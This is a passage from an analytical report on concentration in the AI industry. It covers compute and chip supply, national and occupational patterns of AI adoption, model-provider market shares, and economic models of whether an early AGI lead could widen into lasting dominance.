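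The assumed growth rates may already be out of date. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world's total capacity settled at that growth rate and the two developers still quadrupled theirs each year, they would need every AI chip in the world within three and a half years. It seems more likely that the two developers would slow down too. Long-term contracts tie up much of the existing compute, and once the two had absorbed what they could from others, they could keep quadrupling only if the whole industry's capacity also quadrupled each year. Epoch calculates that spending on AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

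Money may become a limit before chips do. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and revenue has to grow very fast to support such increases. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from about 140% to about 50% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg Opinion. The two companies could still gain a larger share, since 50% a quarter is about fivefold a year, but the slowdown makes five more years at the 2025 pace look doubtful.

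### Which countries have the chips?

About 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These October 2026 figures from Epoch AI's *AI chips* are based on customs records and domestic production data.

These figures are a better guide than the older, widely quoted shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which were 75% for the United States and 15% for China. The older shares describe a dataset of 500 supercomputers, and Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI* reports that the databases behind such counts cover only 10–20% of the world's computing clusters by performance. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's data, warned that the Chinese numbers were lower bounds because China discloses so little. The difference between the older 15% and the newer 10% therefore doesn't show that China's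 share fell.

Location and control can differ. American hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. American companies probably control more than the 72% that is in the United States.

No other country could replace the American share within a few years, because it would have to buy chips from the same factories, which have little spare capacity. But the United States relies on Taiwan for processors, on South Korea for much of its memory and on the Netherlands for lithography machines. Several governments could therefore interrupt the supply of AI, and export controls exploit this kind of dependence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors. Huawei's large AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has only about 7% of the computing capacity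 of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

### Why are there so few suppliers?

The main cause of concentration is fixed costs, which a company must pay however little it sells. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia together spent almost $20 billion on research and development in 2024. For example, a chip that costs $1 billion to design has a design cost of $1,000 per unit if the company sells a million, and $10,000 if it sells 100,000. A company that sells fewer chips has to charge more or earn less, so it has less to spend on its next design. Jackson and Hogg add that long construction times make entry riskier, since a newcomer has to commit its money years before it knows what customers will want. Multi-year contracts and incompatible equipment also discourage customers from changing suppliers.

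Large companies have also been spreading along the AI supply chain. *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), divides the industry into five layers: computing hardware, infrastructure such as data centres, data tools, models and applications. The large listed American AI companies were active in an average of two layers in the early 2000s and three to four by the early 2020s. They also took part in nearly 70% of AI companies' recent investment deals in models and 33% of those in applications.

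A firm's share of one stage of AI supply doesn't show how many other stages it operates in. Google designs chips, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, rents some of it to competitors, and develops frontier models. A serious problem at Google could affect all of these at once. Frost and colleagues also find that AI giants accounted for 21% of capital spending by listed non-financial companies in the United States in 2024, and 26% in South Korea, so their investment decisions can noticeably affect national economies.

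In-house chips are the clearest force against concentration in the chip supply. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That was double the computing power shipped the previous quarter, and about a tenth of all the AI compute that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. OpenAI is also designing its own chips with Broadcom, and has agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival. These projects make Nvidia easier to replace, but they do much less to reduce dependence on TSMC, which also manufactures chips for Nvidia's competitors.

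Among cloud companies, shortages have helped newcomers such as CoreWeave and Nebius, because developers will rent from almost anyone with chips available. But some of the newcomers depend on their suppliers. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and promised to buy, until 2032, any capacity CoreWeave can't sell. Despite the new competition, the five hyperscalers' share of compute rose by eight percentage points in under two years.

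Competition has been stronger among model developers. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief, finds that the market for models has been dynamic over the past three years, while structural risks persist in hardware and data. Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility* describes the leading developers' models as very similar and says that rivals quickly catch up with whichever one is ahead. If so, a developer might be the easiest part of the supply chain to replace, although that also depends on how readily customers switch between models.

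### Would a bust leave fewer firms?

The AI build-out could end in a financial crash, as earlier infrastructure booms did. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, a Brookings Institution article, Wheeler (2026) warns that a bust like those of the American railroads could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Slumps similarly reduced the computer memory industry from more than 20 significant producers to three. Jackson and Hogg expect that a loss of confidence would make it harder for new entrants to raise money.

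Large technology companies are already buying up smaller ones, often through deals that avoid a merger review. In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion to license the technology of the chip startup Groq and hired some of its executives. Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) predicts that a loss of confidence will speed up this consolidation by making startups cheaper to buy.

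How much a bust concentrates ownership depends on who buys the failed companies. When a company with share a buys one with share b, the Herfindahl index rises by 2ab. Suppose a bankrupt cloud company owns 4% of the world's compute. If Google, with a 25% share, buys it, the index rises by 2 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.02, from about 0.12 to 0.14. If a newcomer buys the whole company, the index doesn't change.

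The most likely buyers might be short of money themselves. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five hyperscalers' combined capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The hyperscalers have also invested billions in the frontier developers whose failure might set off the crash. But they are still in a stronger position than OpenAI or Anthropic, because they have other profitable businesses and could cut their building plans.

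The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don’t grieve just yet* points out that the fibre-optic cables left over from the dot-com crash made internet access cheap, and suggests that data centres left idle by an AI crash could similarly lower costs for frugal AI companies. Chips become outdated faster than cables, though, because manufacturers release better ones every year or two. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the benefits would probably not spread as widely as after earlier booms, but identifies research on open-weight models as one asset that could survive a crash and support new companies.

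A bust would probably reduce the number of independent developers and smaller cloud companies, at least for a few years. It could hardly make lithography or advanced chip manufacturing more concentrated than they already are. But it would probably make TSMC and the memory makers cautious again about building factories, as the post-pandemic glut did, and they would be just as hard to replace when demand returned.

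## How concentrated is the use of AI?

No country or profession dominates the use of AI as TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking. In the second quarter of 2026, about a billion people, or 18.8% of the world's population aged 15 to 64, used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, according to Microsoft figures in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). But use looks much more concentrated when measured by conversations instead of people, and even more so when measured by the monetary value of the time AI saves.

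### Countries

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4%. The United States came 21st with 31.3%. A quarter later it was still 21st, with 33.0%, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* (2026).

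Microsoft starts with anonymised data on the use of its own products, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the results are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where coverage is limited. Microsoft counts anyone who used AI during the period, so a person who asked a chatbot one question counts as much as a programmer who runs AI agents all day.

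Anthropic counts conversations instead. It takes a sample of about a million conversations with its Claude models, works out which country each came from, and calculates a usage index, which Anthropic (2026) defines as:

usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of working-age population

Anthropic's index of Claude use is 1 when a country uses Claude as much as its population would predict. In the first figures by country, from August 2025, the index was 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Income explains much of the difference. A country with 1% higher GDP per head typically had an index 0.7% higher. By July 2026 Australia ranked first, with an index above 6 (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*).

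A country's share of total use is its index multiplied by its share of the population, so a country can rank high in total use and low in use per person. A country with 20% of the people and an index of 0.27 has 5.4% of all use, slightly more than the 5% of a country with 1% of the people and an index of 5. In November 2025, India accounted for 5.8% of Claude use, second only to the United States, Anthropic found. But it ranked 101st out of 116 countries in use per person, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic reveals where India’s AI users are* (2026).

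The ranking by total use is the relevant one for judging which countries could change the world total. Worldwide use of Claude would rise by 5.8% if Indians doubled their use, but by only about 0.5% if Singaporeans did, because Singapore has around a thousandth of the world's population. The per-person ranking is more useful for seeing what high adoption looks like before it reaches larger countries.

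The United States had 21.6% of all Claude use in August 2025, according to Anthropic. Microsoft's estimates imply that it has only about 7% of the world's AI users, since it has roughly 4% of working-age people and they are 1.8 times as likely as average to use AI. Part of the difference arises because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so its data leave out the very large number of AI users there. Americans who use AI may also use it more often than users elsewhere, which Microsoft's measure would miss.

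Microsoft reports that the gap between the Global North (rich, industrialised countries) and the Global South is widening. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the two has barely moved:

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
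| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

AI adoption has been growing at nearly the same percentage rate in the Global North and the Global South. The North started higher, so it gains more percentage points, but in relative terms the South is neither catching up nor falling much further behind. The world average implies that about four fifths of working-age people live in the South, so it has more than two thirds of AI users despite its lower adoption rate.

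Claude use per person has also not converged between countries. The differences were stable between August and November 2025 but had grown slightly by February 2026, when the top 20 countries accounted for 48% of use adjusted for population, up from 45% (Anthropic, 2026).

Gaps between US states have been closing, though perhaps more slowly than they first seemed to be. Anthropic's researchers assumed that the gap between each state's index and 1, measured in logarithms, shrinks by a fixed proportion every quarter. They estimated from the August and November data that about 77% of the gap remains after each quarter, so a state that starts at 2 would be at about 1.09 after two years. The company concluded that states could reach equal use in two to five years, roughly ten times faster than important technologies spread in the twentieth century. In March 2026, with another three months of data,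 it revised the estimate to five to nine years. Some of the early convergence may have been noise. Each sample covered a single week, and a state with an unusually high figure in one sample will probably have a more ordinary one in the next, even if its underlying use hasn't changed.

One product can affect a whole country's adoption of AI. South Korea's adoption rate rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, and Microsoft connects the rise to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was substantially better at Korean than earlier models. The rate rose by another 6.4 points in early 2026 and 3.5 points in the following quarter. But models in general were getting better at languages other than English, so many Koreans would probably have started using AI anyway. If GPT-5 brought the increase forward by six months, it was pivotal over that period but not over five years.

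### Firms

The OECD reports that 20.2% of firms in OECD countries with data used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2023. Among large firms, 52.0% used it, compared with 17.4% of small ones. Use was highest in the information and communication industry, at 57.3% of firms, followed by professional and scientific services at 36.8%. In Sweden, 87.9% of information and communication firms already used AI, so that share has little room to grow.

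The figures for the United States are similar. About a quarter of businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey results that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In computing and publishing the share is above 60%.

AI adoption is growing fastest in percentage terms in some lagging industries. The number of adopters rose by 62.5% in a year in accommodation and food services, and by 59.1% in construction. As with countries, these industries aren't necessarily catching up. If adoption rises from 8% to 13% in one industry and from 40% to 50% in another, it has grown faster in the first (62.5% compared with 25%), but the gap between them has widened from 32 to 37 percentage points.

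Surveys of whether firms use AI are a poor guide to how much each firm uses. Most firms are small, so the percentage that use AI mainly reflects small firms, while a few large customers could account for most of the spending. Suppose 1,000 companies buy AI from one developer, and ten spend $1 million a year each while the other 990 spend $1,000. A survey would count all 1,000 equally as adopters, but the top ten provide 91% of the developer's revenue.

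Differences of this size are plausible because tasks need very different amounts of computing. Developers usually charge businesses by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Anthropic (2026) found that a typical work conversation about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. One conversation about building an app therefore used about as many tokens as 15 explanations. Work associated with the best-paid third of occupations also used about twice as many tokens per conversation as work associated with the worst-paid third.

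Business use is also concentrated in fewer tasks than consumer use. The ten most common tasks made up 33% of the traffic that businesses and software developers sent to Claude from their own programs in February 2026, up from 28% the previous August. Between November and February, the top ten tasks on Claude's consumer website fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, partly because programmers moved to Claude Code, a tool built for programming.

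Heavy dependence on a few customers is mostly a danger to the developer. In the example, losing one large customer would cut the developer's revenue by 9%, which could matter a great deal if it has long-term contracts for data centres. But total AI use might hardly fall. Computing power was scarce in 2026, so other customers would quickly have bought what the departing customer no longer used.

### Occupations

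Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper, measured whether AI saves time mainly for well-paid or badly paid workers. They used Anthropic's data, which match each conversation to a task from a US government list and estimate how long the task would take with and without AI. Fan and Nguyen then grouped the tasks into nine broad occupations and calculated a concentration index for each country:

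index = (2/μ) × Σ g × (R − ½) × e

For each occupation, g is its share of all the hours that AI saves and e is its share of employment. R is the occupation's midpoint on the country's wage ladder, which runs from 0 for the lowest-paid worker to 1 for the highest-paid. The term μ is the sum of g × e over all occupations. The index can't exceed 1. It is positive if AI mostly helps occupations in the upper half of the ladder and negative if it mostly helps those in the lower half.

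In February 2026 the index was 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. Fan and Nguyen conclude that the gains are fairly broad in the United States, but that almost all of them go to a small professional group in Tanzania.

The US figure is less reassuring than it looks, because AI use is concentrated in professional work there as well as in Tanzania. Professionals make up 23% of US workers and receive 84% of the hours saved. If they received all of the hours, the formula would reduce to 2 × (R − ½), and with their R of about 0.767 the index would be 0.53, only slightly above the actual 0.49. In Tanzania, fewer than 5% of workers are professionals, and they are near the very top of the wage distribution, so the index is almost certain to be close to 1 if they do most of the work done with AI. Much of the difference between the two countries' indices therefore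 comes from the size of their professional classes.

The formula also counts each occupation's size twice, because it multiplies by employment when the occupation's share of hours already reflects how many people work in it. As a result, the index isn't always zero when AI saves time in proportion to employment, although Fan and Nguyen intend it to be. A standard index calculated from the US shares they publish would be about 0.44, which wouldn't change the general picture.

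Missing data is a bigger problem, especially for poor countries. To protect privacy, Anthropic withholds a task from a country's data when too few people there used Claude for it. About 29% of conversations in the country data have no task attached, mainly for this reason. Where Claude has few users, only the most common tasks remain, and those are often programming. In 20 of the 81 countries with data for all three periods, every classified conversation was in a single occupational group. An index near 1 may be partly due to the missing data on rarer uses.

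Fan and Nguyen's data cover consumer conversations on Claude's website for one week at a time. They exclude China, other companies' products and the traffic that businesses send through their own programs. Computing occupations account for roughly 30% of Claude's use but only 4% of American jobs. ChatGPT users may well be more varied, so including them would lower the index. But about half of the excluded business traffic is computing work, so including that traffic would raise it.

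Use seems to be spreading to other occupations. The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, compared with 32 of 108 in the previous three months. Fan and Nguyen acknowledge that Claude's customer base was growing and becoming more varied at the time, so the change may reflect shifts in Claude's use more than in AI use generally.

Fan and Nguyen also estimate that the time AI saves is worth $2.7 trillion a year, with a range of $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion depending on how they scale up from Claude to all AI products. High-income countries account for 96% of this value, even though two thirds of users are in the Global South. Wages explain much of the gap because Fan and Nguyen value each hour at local pay, so an hour saved by a worker who earns a tenth as much counts for a tenth as much.

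### Model providers

A provider's market share depends most on how the market is defined. Fan and Nguyen collected outside estimates of Claude's share to scale up their results. Claude had 3–4% of web traffic to AI chatbots, about 29% of the market for business assistants, and 41–54% of the market for AI coding tools. They settled on an estimate of 25% for professional use.

If Anthropic had closed in early 2026, most chatbot users would hardly have noticed, but perhaps half of coding-tool customers would have needed a replacement. Claude alone would add about 0.001 to the Herfindahl index for chatbots and between 0.17 and 0.29 to the index for coding tools. These estimates come from different sources with different methods, so the precise numbers are unreliable, but the difference between the two markets is too large to be explained by measurement error.

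How long customers would take to recover depends on how easily they can switch. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that have adopted Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), these companies include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good enough. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

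These cases suggest that American developers can't rely on keeping customers who find something cheaper. Yet the chairs warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years. These claims could both be right, because switching is easier for new uses than for established ones. A company can try a new model on one product in an afternoon, but once it has adapted the model to its own data and built it into dozens of products, it has to test them all again to replace it.

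Developers can't recall open-weight models, so if a Chinese developer shut down or fell out with Washington, users would lose only future improvements. Any hidden fault in the copies they had already downloaded would remain. The chairs' security concern is therefore more about what the models might do than about whether they will remain available.

Customers already choose between one company's models according to the task. Anthropic sells models at different prices, and paying users of its website used the most capable family, Opus, for 55% of computing tasks but only 45% of educational ones. For each extra $10 in the hourly wage associated with a task, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points on the website and by 2.8 points among business and developer customers. Business and developer customers, who build AI into their own software, evidently compare price and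 quality task by task. They can also compare models from different companies, although Anthropic's data can't show how many do.

Experience with one company's AI might make customers less likely to switch to another's. People who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users, and about 4 points more likely after Anthropic's researchers adjusted for task, model, country and other differences. If these users had learned skills that work only with Claude, they would lose the benefit of those skills by switching. But most of what people learn about giving AI clear instructions would probably be useful with any model. The difference may not come from learning, since people who got poor results were more likely to have given up before six months.

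### Does adoption matter more than invention?

Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that the United States leads the world in AI innovation but ranks only 21st in adoption. The United Arab Emirates ranks first in adoption, but none of the five frontier developers in Epoch AI's estimates is based there. Whether innovation or adoption matters more to the path of AI depends on the outcome, and the best-known argument that adoption matters more is about national power.

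In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that gains most from general-purpose technologies such as electricity is the one that spreads them best. These technologies raise productivity by spreading through many industries, which takes decades. That requires large numbers of ordinary engineers, and schools and standards that connect them with industry, more than a few brilliant inventors. Ding is arguing against the older view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits while it is ahead. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States was better at spreading new machinery and production methods through its factories, and it became the leading economy. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and some kinds of chips, but the United States gained more from computers because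 they spread more widely through its economy.

Microsoft's ranking is a poor test of Ding's theory, which is about whether factories, hospitals and banks reorganise their work around a technology. The ranking measures the share of people who have recently used a chatbot, which is at best weak evidence of that. The OECD and Census figures are more relevant, but they don't distinguish firms that have rebuilt their operations around AI from firms whose staff sometimes use it to write emails.

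In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan apply a similar idea to AI's effects in general. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how soon the effects arrive. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic model still has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, retrain its staff and satisfy its insurers. If that takes five years, it makes little difference whether the model came out in January or April, or which company made it. If they are right, a few months' lead in capability would rarely be pivotal for the economy, though a government that removed the obstacles to adoption might be.

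Surveys of firms partly support them. Fan and Nguyen cite research covering the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia in which most firms reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity so far. Software development has changed much faster. Microsoft counted 83,000 code contributions associated with AI agents on GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase. Programmers can adopt a new tool without consulting many other people, and they can test whether its code works. Kapoor and colleagues expect something like this because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

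The most serious problem with their view is that AI research is itself largely software. A frontier developer that uses AI to improve AI doesn't need to persuade hospitals or banks to adopt it. It can give a new model to its own researchers before release, and if they work faster, the next model arrives sooner. Several thousand people might be enough to change the pace of progress everywhere, and they would be too few to show up in a survey of a billion users. In August 2025, about 5% of the traffic that Anthropic sampled from its business and developer customers was already for developing and evaluating AI systems, and that didn't include use by the company's own staff.

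Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Developers also need outside customers, because they pay for compute with revenue or with money from investors who expect revenue. Slow adoption would therefore eventually slow research too, but investors can cover the shortfall for some years, which may be all the time automated research needs.

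Adoption matters most for who gets the economic gains and how soon. Invention matters more for when a capability first exists, and it can also matter more for some risks, because a model that helps one malicious person design a pathogen is dangerous even if almost nobody else uses it.

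## Under what conditions would an early lead keep growing?

The Industrial Revolution began the Great Divergence, when the industrialising countries pulled far ahead of the rest. Over the last 25 years the gap has narrowed, because many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* asks whether AI could cause a second Great Divergence, but leaves AGI outside its scope.

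Two models deal with AGI directly. Tom Davidson's (Forethought, August 2025) describes how one country might outgrow the rest of the world if economies grow faster as they get bigger. Sytsma's (RAND, February 2026) describes how leads in technology, deployment and hardware might reinforce each other. In both models, whether the lead keeps growing depends heavily on how quickly followers can copy the leader.

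### Growth that speeds up with size

If two economies grow by the same percentage every year, the larger one stays larger by the same factor. Davidson argues that AGI could end this pattern. Today a country can spend its output on more machines but can't simply buy more workers. Once AI and robots can do all the work that people do, it can buy more labour too. That labour produces more output, which the country can spend on still more labour and machines, so its growth rate rises. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

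The model gives every country the same formula and a different starting size:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is output at the start, Y(t) is output after t years, and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate at any moment is k × Y, so a country that is twice as big grows twice as fast. With k = 0.01 and starting sizes of 2 and 1, the leader begins by growing at 2% a year and the follower at 1%:

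| Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it must stop describing reality before then. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which examines similar equations for AI research, shows that growth can head for infinity at a fixed date only if the time for each trip round the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. Robots can't meet that condition, because building a factory takes some minimum time. But a lead can widen dramatically even if output always stays finite, as it does when the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of size. In that case, a twofold lead becomes 6.6-fold after one unit of time and 168-fold after two.

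The follower in the table would stay 50 years behind the leader for as long as the formula held. It reaches a size of 2 in year 50, exactly 50 years after the leader. The ratio of their sizes still rises, because 50 years of growth increases size by a larger factor when growth is faster. Kokotajlo drew this distinction with the two identical cars in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

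This kind of lead disappears if growth has a ceiling. Suppose neither economy can exceed 100, because technology stops improving or resources run out. The leader reaches 100 in year 49 and the follower in year 99, and then they are equal. Davidson therefore considers whether the leader could use its temporary advantage to claim resources that nobody owns yet. These are mainly in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that produced 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system could stay ahead permanently. Davidson leaves open whether a country could claim a share of space resources much larger than its share of world output.

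### Trade and self-sufficiency

The formula assumes that each country grows entirely by its own efforts. Davidson points out that when countries trade, the relevant unit is the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow without trade, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output for its lead to keep growing.

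Davidson thinks the United States might come to produce more than half of world output on its own through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio between them would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States 73% of the world total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

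But a narrow majority would be a weak basis for dominance. According to the formula, a bloc that starts with 51% of world output must grow about 220-fold to become ten times as large as the rest of the world. A country that starts with two thirds needs only ninefold growth. The smaller the majority, the more likely growth is to reach some limit before the lead becomes decisive.

No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows about lithography before it could expand chip production. Davidson imagines that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third, so a leader with 60% of total output would still have 60%. But the damage might be unequal. If the leader's output fell to a third and everyone else's fell only to half, each side would have 20 of the original 100 units, and the leader would lose its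 majority.

Davidson expects a leader to avoid this by replacing foreign suppliers gradually. The leader could also threaten to leave in order to negotiate trade deals that preserve its lead. Somewhat slower growth would matter little if output was doubling every year or even every week. This is a reasonable reply once growth is that fast, but until then the leader still needs its foreign suppliers in order to build the AI that would produce the growth.

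### Could the followers copy?

Davidson thinks copying is a much stronger objection. A follower doesn't have to repeat the leader's research, which is one reason Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century. If a company sells access to its AI, others can train their own models on the answers, and if it sells robots, buyers can take them apart to learn how they work.

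AI companies would also have strong reasons to help foreigners catch up. AI can supply thinking, but producing goods also takes factories, raw materials and manual labor, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI company could therefore earn a lot by helping German manufacturers build robots, which would then build the next generation of robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid sales that make America richer, on the grounds that they enrich the rest of the world even more.

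In a reply to Davidson, Kokotajlo built on the argument about secrecy from his own 2019 post. He objected that human engineers copy at human speed, however fast the leader is moving. If a follower takes a year to copy a product, the leader normally makes a year's progress in the meantime. If AI has made the leader's research 100 times faster, the leader makes a century's progress, and the copy is obsolete before the follower can sell it. Kokotajlo also expects spying to become less effective, because AI systems would replace the people who know the secrets.

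Davidson answered that followers would have AI too. If their AI also made copying 100 times faster, it would take less than four days, and they would again be only one year's worth of progress behind. Copying should be somewhat easier to speed up than invention, since the copier starts with clues. Davidson and Kokotajlo therefore disagree mostly about whether followers would have AI nearly as good as the leader's at the critical time. Kokotajlo expects they wouldn't, and that a lead of six months could be enough.

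Whether an early lead keeps growing depends partly on whether the leader sells access to its best models. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7 and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A competitor that can use GPT-8 might then build GPT-9 first, without having paid for the two earlier steps. Commenters suggested that the leader would keep its best models for its own researchers or limit outsiders' use of them. Either would probably work for a while, but the leader would give up revenue that it could have spent on compute. Someone might also steal the model.

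Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. This would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind. It could also happen if a small group seized power in the leading country and used obedient AI to control its economy. In either case, the decision to stop the spread would matter at least as much as the lead in making the country pivotal.

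### Would the winners stay together?

The last objection is that a bloc that excludes others sets a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that some would take the risk, and that AI might help them make promises they couldn't break. More convincingly, a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop half of its economy from breaking away. An alliance has no such government, so the export-control route would depend mainly on its members continuing to share an ideology.

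A company would be better coordinated than a country and could more easily refuse deals that helped its competitors. But it would start from a much smaller base. In Davidson's scenario, a company first gains a monopoly on the most capable AI, perhaps by automating its research and then buying most of the world's compute. It also acquires $1 trillion of factories and robots, compared with about $400 trillion of such physical capital in the rest of the world. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months, possibly before anyone else had comparable AI.

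Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, in which case the company would need almost nine years. The scenario is somewhat more plausible in a later note in the article, where it starts after an intelligence explosion in software, when the company's AI would be much better at designing robots. Davidson still considers it unlikely because the government would have strong security reasons to intervene and the company's factories would be hard to hide.

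### How the RAND model works

Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if feedback keeps widening its lead, so that the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time. This is weaker than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage because it doesn't imply that the leader can force the follower to do anything.

The model tracks three gaps between the economies:

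- **Technology (Δx)** is the difference in how productive each unit of work is, whether a person or an AI does it.
- **Deployment (Δz)** is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses in addition to its human labour.
- **Hardware (Δh)** is the difference in the capacity to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity.

Sytsma measures the gaps in natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means that the two are equal, 0.5 means that the leader has 1.65 times as much, and 4.6 means that it has 100 times as much. The gaps change as follows:

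yearly change in Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

yearly change in Δz = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (any excess of Δz over Δh)

yearly change in Δh = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

Δy is the income gap, and the other symbols are constants:

| Constant | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 each |
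| λx | How fast a technology lead feeds on itself (positive) or diffuses (negative) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | How much technology improves through learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| λz | How fast a deployment lead fades through saturation and imitation | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
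| μ | How much higher income increases hardware investment | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λh | How fast a hardware lead fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |

An economy can only learn from AI that it runs, so β multiplies the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps. When investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is the sum of the technology and deployment gaps, Δx + Δz. When investment responds slowly, they at first produce only 70% of that income gap, and the rest follows as the leader accumulates capital. Slow investment therefore delays the effect of a lead but doesn't stop the lead from widening.

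### When feedback outruns diffusion

Even if technology diffuses, a lead can grow through what Sytsma calls the development flywheel. The leader uses more AI, learns from using it, improves the technology and so uses still more. With plenty of hardware and both λx and λz negative, the gaps grow if:

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the learning loop. The right side combines the two forces that work against it, diffusion of the technology and saturation of its uses. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2 and the two gaps are equal. If β and ρ are 0.1, learning adds 10% to each gap every year while diffusion and saturation remove 20%, so both gaps shrink by about 10% a year. If β and ρ are 0.3, both gaps grow by about 10% a year.

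Small differences in these constants have very large effects because the gaps are logarithms. If both gaps start at 0.25, the leader has 1.65 times the follower's income. If the gaps then grow at 10% a year for 20 years, the leader has about 40 times the follower's income.

A separate loop takes over when hardware is scarce. Higher income pays for more chips and data centres, these allow more deployment, the leader learns from the deployment, and better technology raises its income again. If investment responds quickly, the gaps grow when:

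βμ > λx(λh + μ)

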